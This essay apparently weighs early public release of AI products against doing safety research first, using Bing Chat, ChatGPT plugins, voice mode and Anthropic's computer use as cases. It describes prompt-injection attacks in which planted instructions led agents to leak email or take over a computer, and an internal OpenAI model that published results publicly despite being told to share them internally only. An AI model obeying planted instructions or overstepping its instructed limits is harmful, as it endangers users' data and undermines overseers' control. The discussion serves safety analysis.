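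The strength of the argument for early release depends on the alternative. Suppose planted instructions fool an agent 10,000 times a year until someone builds a defence, which takes two years of work. Each success costs the victim $100 today but will cost $1,000 in two years, when people trust agents with more. If the company launches now, users lose $2 million before the defence is ready. If it waits two years and only then launches and starts work on the defence, they lose $20 million. If it builds the defence before launching, they lose almost nothing except two years' use of the product. Early release is therefore much better than waiting without doing the research, but it is better than doing the research first only if the product is very useful in those two years or if nobody can build the defence without real users.

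### The case against

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024, the same week OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice mode. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic, Fortune reported.

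This is one former employee's account, and he was mainly concerned with systems much more powerful than ChatGPT with plugins. It doesn't show that any particular product should have waited, but a company that left its safety researchers short of computing power might well have spent an extra six months on something other than safety research.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, compares how OpenAI and Anthropic behaved. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the paper, which is about costly signals, meaning statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it doesn't keep its word. Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out but held it back until another company had released something similar. By giving up possible revenue, Anthropic made its stated concern for safety easier to believe.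 The paper praises Anthropic for being willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude shows that a company with a working chatbot could wait. It's weaker evidence that waiting made anyone safer, since ChatGPT came out anyway and Claude followed. A company can also delay a release with good intentions and still fix nothing. Two years later, Anthropic released computer use three months before OpenAI did.

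Another objection is that early release exposes people to risks they haven't agreed to. OpenAI's red-teamers knew that plugins allowed prompt injection, but subscribers who connected their mailboxes couldn't look up how often such attacks succeeded. The people who had emailed those subscribers had no say in whether the mailboxes were connected.

Products may also become harder to withdraw as they become more valuable. In 2016, according to Semafor, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline less than 24 hours after launch. When Bing's chatbot gave hostile replies in 2023, Microsoft limited the length of chats, then announced a smartphone version five days later. Tay's posts were arguably worse, but Microsoft also had much more to lose by withdrawing Bing. Reid Blackman, an ethics consultant quoted by Semafor, thought it "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect companies to make great financial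 sacrifices that no law requires.

People on either side of this question can cite OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI now describes its decision to withhold the model as "outsized caution". The Decoder reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees and says the gradual release was already iterative deployment. When a cautious release causes no known harm, it's hard to tell whether the caution worked or was unnecessary.

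### Researchers before the public

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an option between publishing a model and withholding it. The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through an interface, with rules about who may use it and for what. Users can't copy or alter the model to get around the rules, and the developer can withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe.

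By that definition, all four products already had structured access. Microsoft could quickly cap Bing's conversations because the model ran on its servers. But Shevlane also wanted outside researchers to get deeper access than ordinary users. They might study a model's inner workings through the interface, or send the developer an analysis program to run for them. A developer could easily use his tiers of access to give researchers access first, though he doesn't propose this.

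On 23 March 2023, OpenAI invited researchers to apply to its access programme in the same post that launched plugins, so those outside its red team had no head start. If it had given a dozen independent researchers the plugins six months earlier, with test mailboxes that held no real email, they would probably have found both the email theft and the image leak, as Rehberger did soon after the launch. But when he reported the leak, OpenAI told him it planned no change. Early access achieves little unless the company also has to deal with the researchers' findings before it launches.

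A company that picks its own researchers may prefer people who are unlikely to embarrass it. Shevlane takes seriously the worry that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He suggests that governments could require a minimum level of access for outside researchers, or that an independent body could host many developers' models and decide who may use them.

Anthropic gave specialists access first when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Only selected technology partners could use the model, but Anthropic still published a 244-page system card, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Sixty-three days later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which it described as similarly capable, to the public, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The partners mainly worked on protecting software against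 what such models can do, so this wasn't quite a test of the product's own defences. Releasing to specialists first could work for an agent that reads email.

### What six months could have changed

| Launch | Was the failure known? | Was there a working technique? | What six more months could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Yes, from complaints by users in India | Yes, a turn cap | A cap at launch, and much of the work on long conversations |
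| ChatGPT plugins | Yes, from OpenAI's red-teamers | Yes for limiting damage, no for reliably resisting instructions | Isolation, confirmations and limits on images |
| Voice: imitation | Yes | Yes, by the first release | Little |
| Voice: attachment | Suspected, from testers' remarks | No | A first controlled trial |
| Computer use | Yes, for 607 days | Only partial ones | A launch with a measured but partial defence |

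By June 2023, after several months of work, Microsoft's chatbot could hold long conversations without outbursts. A launch in August would have left time for all of that work if somebody at Microsoft had noticed the problem. The unread complaints from India suggest that more time alone might not have been enough.

Plugins launched without a technique for making the model resist planted instructions. In papers published in 2024, Hines and colleagues reduced the attack success rate by marking untrusted text, and Wallace and colleagues reduced it by training the model to rank its instructions. Both teams used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model OpenAI already had when it launched plugins, and neither experiment needed millions of users. A funded team that had started when Willison named the problem in September 2022 might have had some results by the launch.

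The case for doing the safety research first is easier to make in hindsight. The attacks on Bing and ChatGPT may have drawn researchers to the problem, and the defences those researchers developed were incomplete. A six-month delay starting in March 2023 would have ended about seven months before Wallace and colleagues published their work.

The same delay would have moved Anthropic's computer use beta to April 2025. By then, OpenAI had launched Operator with a partial defence whose effectiveness it had measured, and Anthropic could perhaps have done the same. The much stronger defences of August 2026 came 22 months after the actual beta.

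A fixed-length delay is therefore a poor remedy. In August 2026, after OpenAI had paused some of its work, Toner argued that developers should take "enough time" to reach a reasonable standard of safety, voluntarily or under compulsion, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Enough time might have been a few weeks for Bing's cap and close to two years for an agent in a signed-in browser.

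### Which knowledge needed millions of users?

OpenAI is right that some facts can only be learned from real use. No test team can find out how often criminals will plant instructions for an agent, or which frauds they will prefer, because that depends on what people outside the company do once the product is popular.

Finding rare patterns among users also requires a large number of people. Suppose one user in 1,000 becomes unhealthily attached to a chatbot's voice. A trial of 981 people, the number in the study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, would include about one such user on average and would have a 37% chance of including none. A service with a million users would have about 1,000 such users.

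OpenAI could have studied the heaviest users of ChatGPT's older voice mode before releasing a more realistic voice. The older mode came out in September 2023, ten months before the first subscribers got the new one. Emotional cues later turned out to be slightly more common in the older mode.

Most of the failures in these episodes took only a few people to find. One user in India got hostile replies from Sydney. Rehberger demonstrated both the email theft through plugins and the takeover of a computer running Claude. A test team can also measure attack success rates before a launch, as OpenAI did for Operator.

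A more recent case shows what a company can learn without a public launch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods, which a limited group used inside the company. It misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. Once, it published its results on a public website, although it had been told to share them only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions instead of single actions.

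OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gave no rates, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI considers the episode support for iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence that a fixed set of tests misses things, but weak evidence for releasing a product to the public, since the company found the problems through internal use. Internal use also has limits, because a small group of staff doesn't attract the attackers that a consumer product does, and the model's actions reached the public internet anyway.

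thezvi welcomed OpenAI's decision to take the model down but warned that iteration works only if it leads to the underlying problem. A company that keeps patching the latest symptom is, in his words, "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT's image leak looks more like patching, since researchers kept finding ways around the fix.

### Anthropic's prediction and its record

Anthropic hoped that releasing computer use early would let it start on the problems before the stakes were too high. It did start on them, but by the measure it had chosen, the stakes may have risen while its defences were still weak. In May 2025, seven months after the beta, it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections. When the Chrome pilot began three months later, 11.2% of planted attacks still succeeded. Anthropic called this "a meaningful improvement over our existing Computer Use capability"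 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025), which suggests that developers using the beta had even weaker protection.

The comparison is a little harsh, because Anthropic applied Level 3 to Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed it, and because Level 3 concerns different harms. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its purpose is to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to prevent the theft of their weights. Neither purpose covers an agent that deletes somebody's email. Still, Anthropic had used these levels to justify the timing of computer use, because it thought the skill might make catastrophic risks worse.

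The Level 3 protections also show that defences can come before the products that need them. Anthropic began preparing them when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require them, because it expected that a later one might. The same company had released computer use before it had a reliable defence. Its policy required Level 3 protections for any model that might have crossed a certain threshold, but it had no such rule for planted instructions. The Level 3 work may also have been easier, since developers had spent years training chat models to refuse dangerous questions.

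Anthropic's later results are much better. It reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 on an internal test that combines known techniques, and by August 2026 its current models did nearly as well against new attacks from professional red-teamers. But in February that year, persistent attackers still beat Opus 4.6 in more than half of the screen-based tests, even with safeguards, and by April Anthropic had a model that it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. Anthropic met the problem early, as it had wanted to, but was still far from a reliable defence when its models became more dangerous.

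### Did the launches produce the defences?

Better defences came after the launches, but the launches may not have caused them. Models improved generally over the same period, and much of the work on planted instructions took place inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both tested their products with automated attackers, which a company can do without customers. Anthropic also says that its library of attacks draws partly on monitoring of real use, but it hasn't said how much.

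Anthropic could test this by training one copy of a model only on attacks its own testers had invented, and another on the same number of attacks, some of them from real use. An outside team would then attack both copies. If the second copy resisted clearly better, real use had revealed something the testers had missed. If the two did equally well, the launch had added little. The result would be hard to interpret if the testers had borrowed ideas from public incidents, so Anthropic would also need to record where each attack came from.

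The launches may also have helped by getting the companies' attention. Earlier warnings to both Microsoft and OpenAI had achieved little, but Microsoft capped Bing's conversations after the hostile replies made the news, and OpenAI removed Chat with Code within hours of bad publicity. Checking whether this is a general pattern would require knowing how many people and how much computing power each company assigned to these defences before and after each public failure.

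If spending rose sharply after the failures, early release helped produce the defences, mainly by embarrassing the companies. Requiring products to pass an outside test before launch might create the same urgency without using customers to find the failures.
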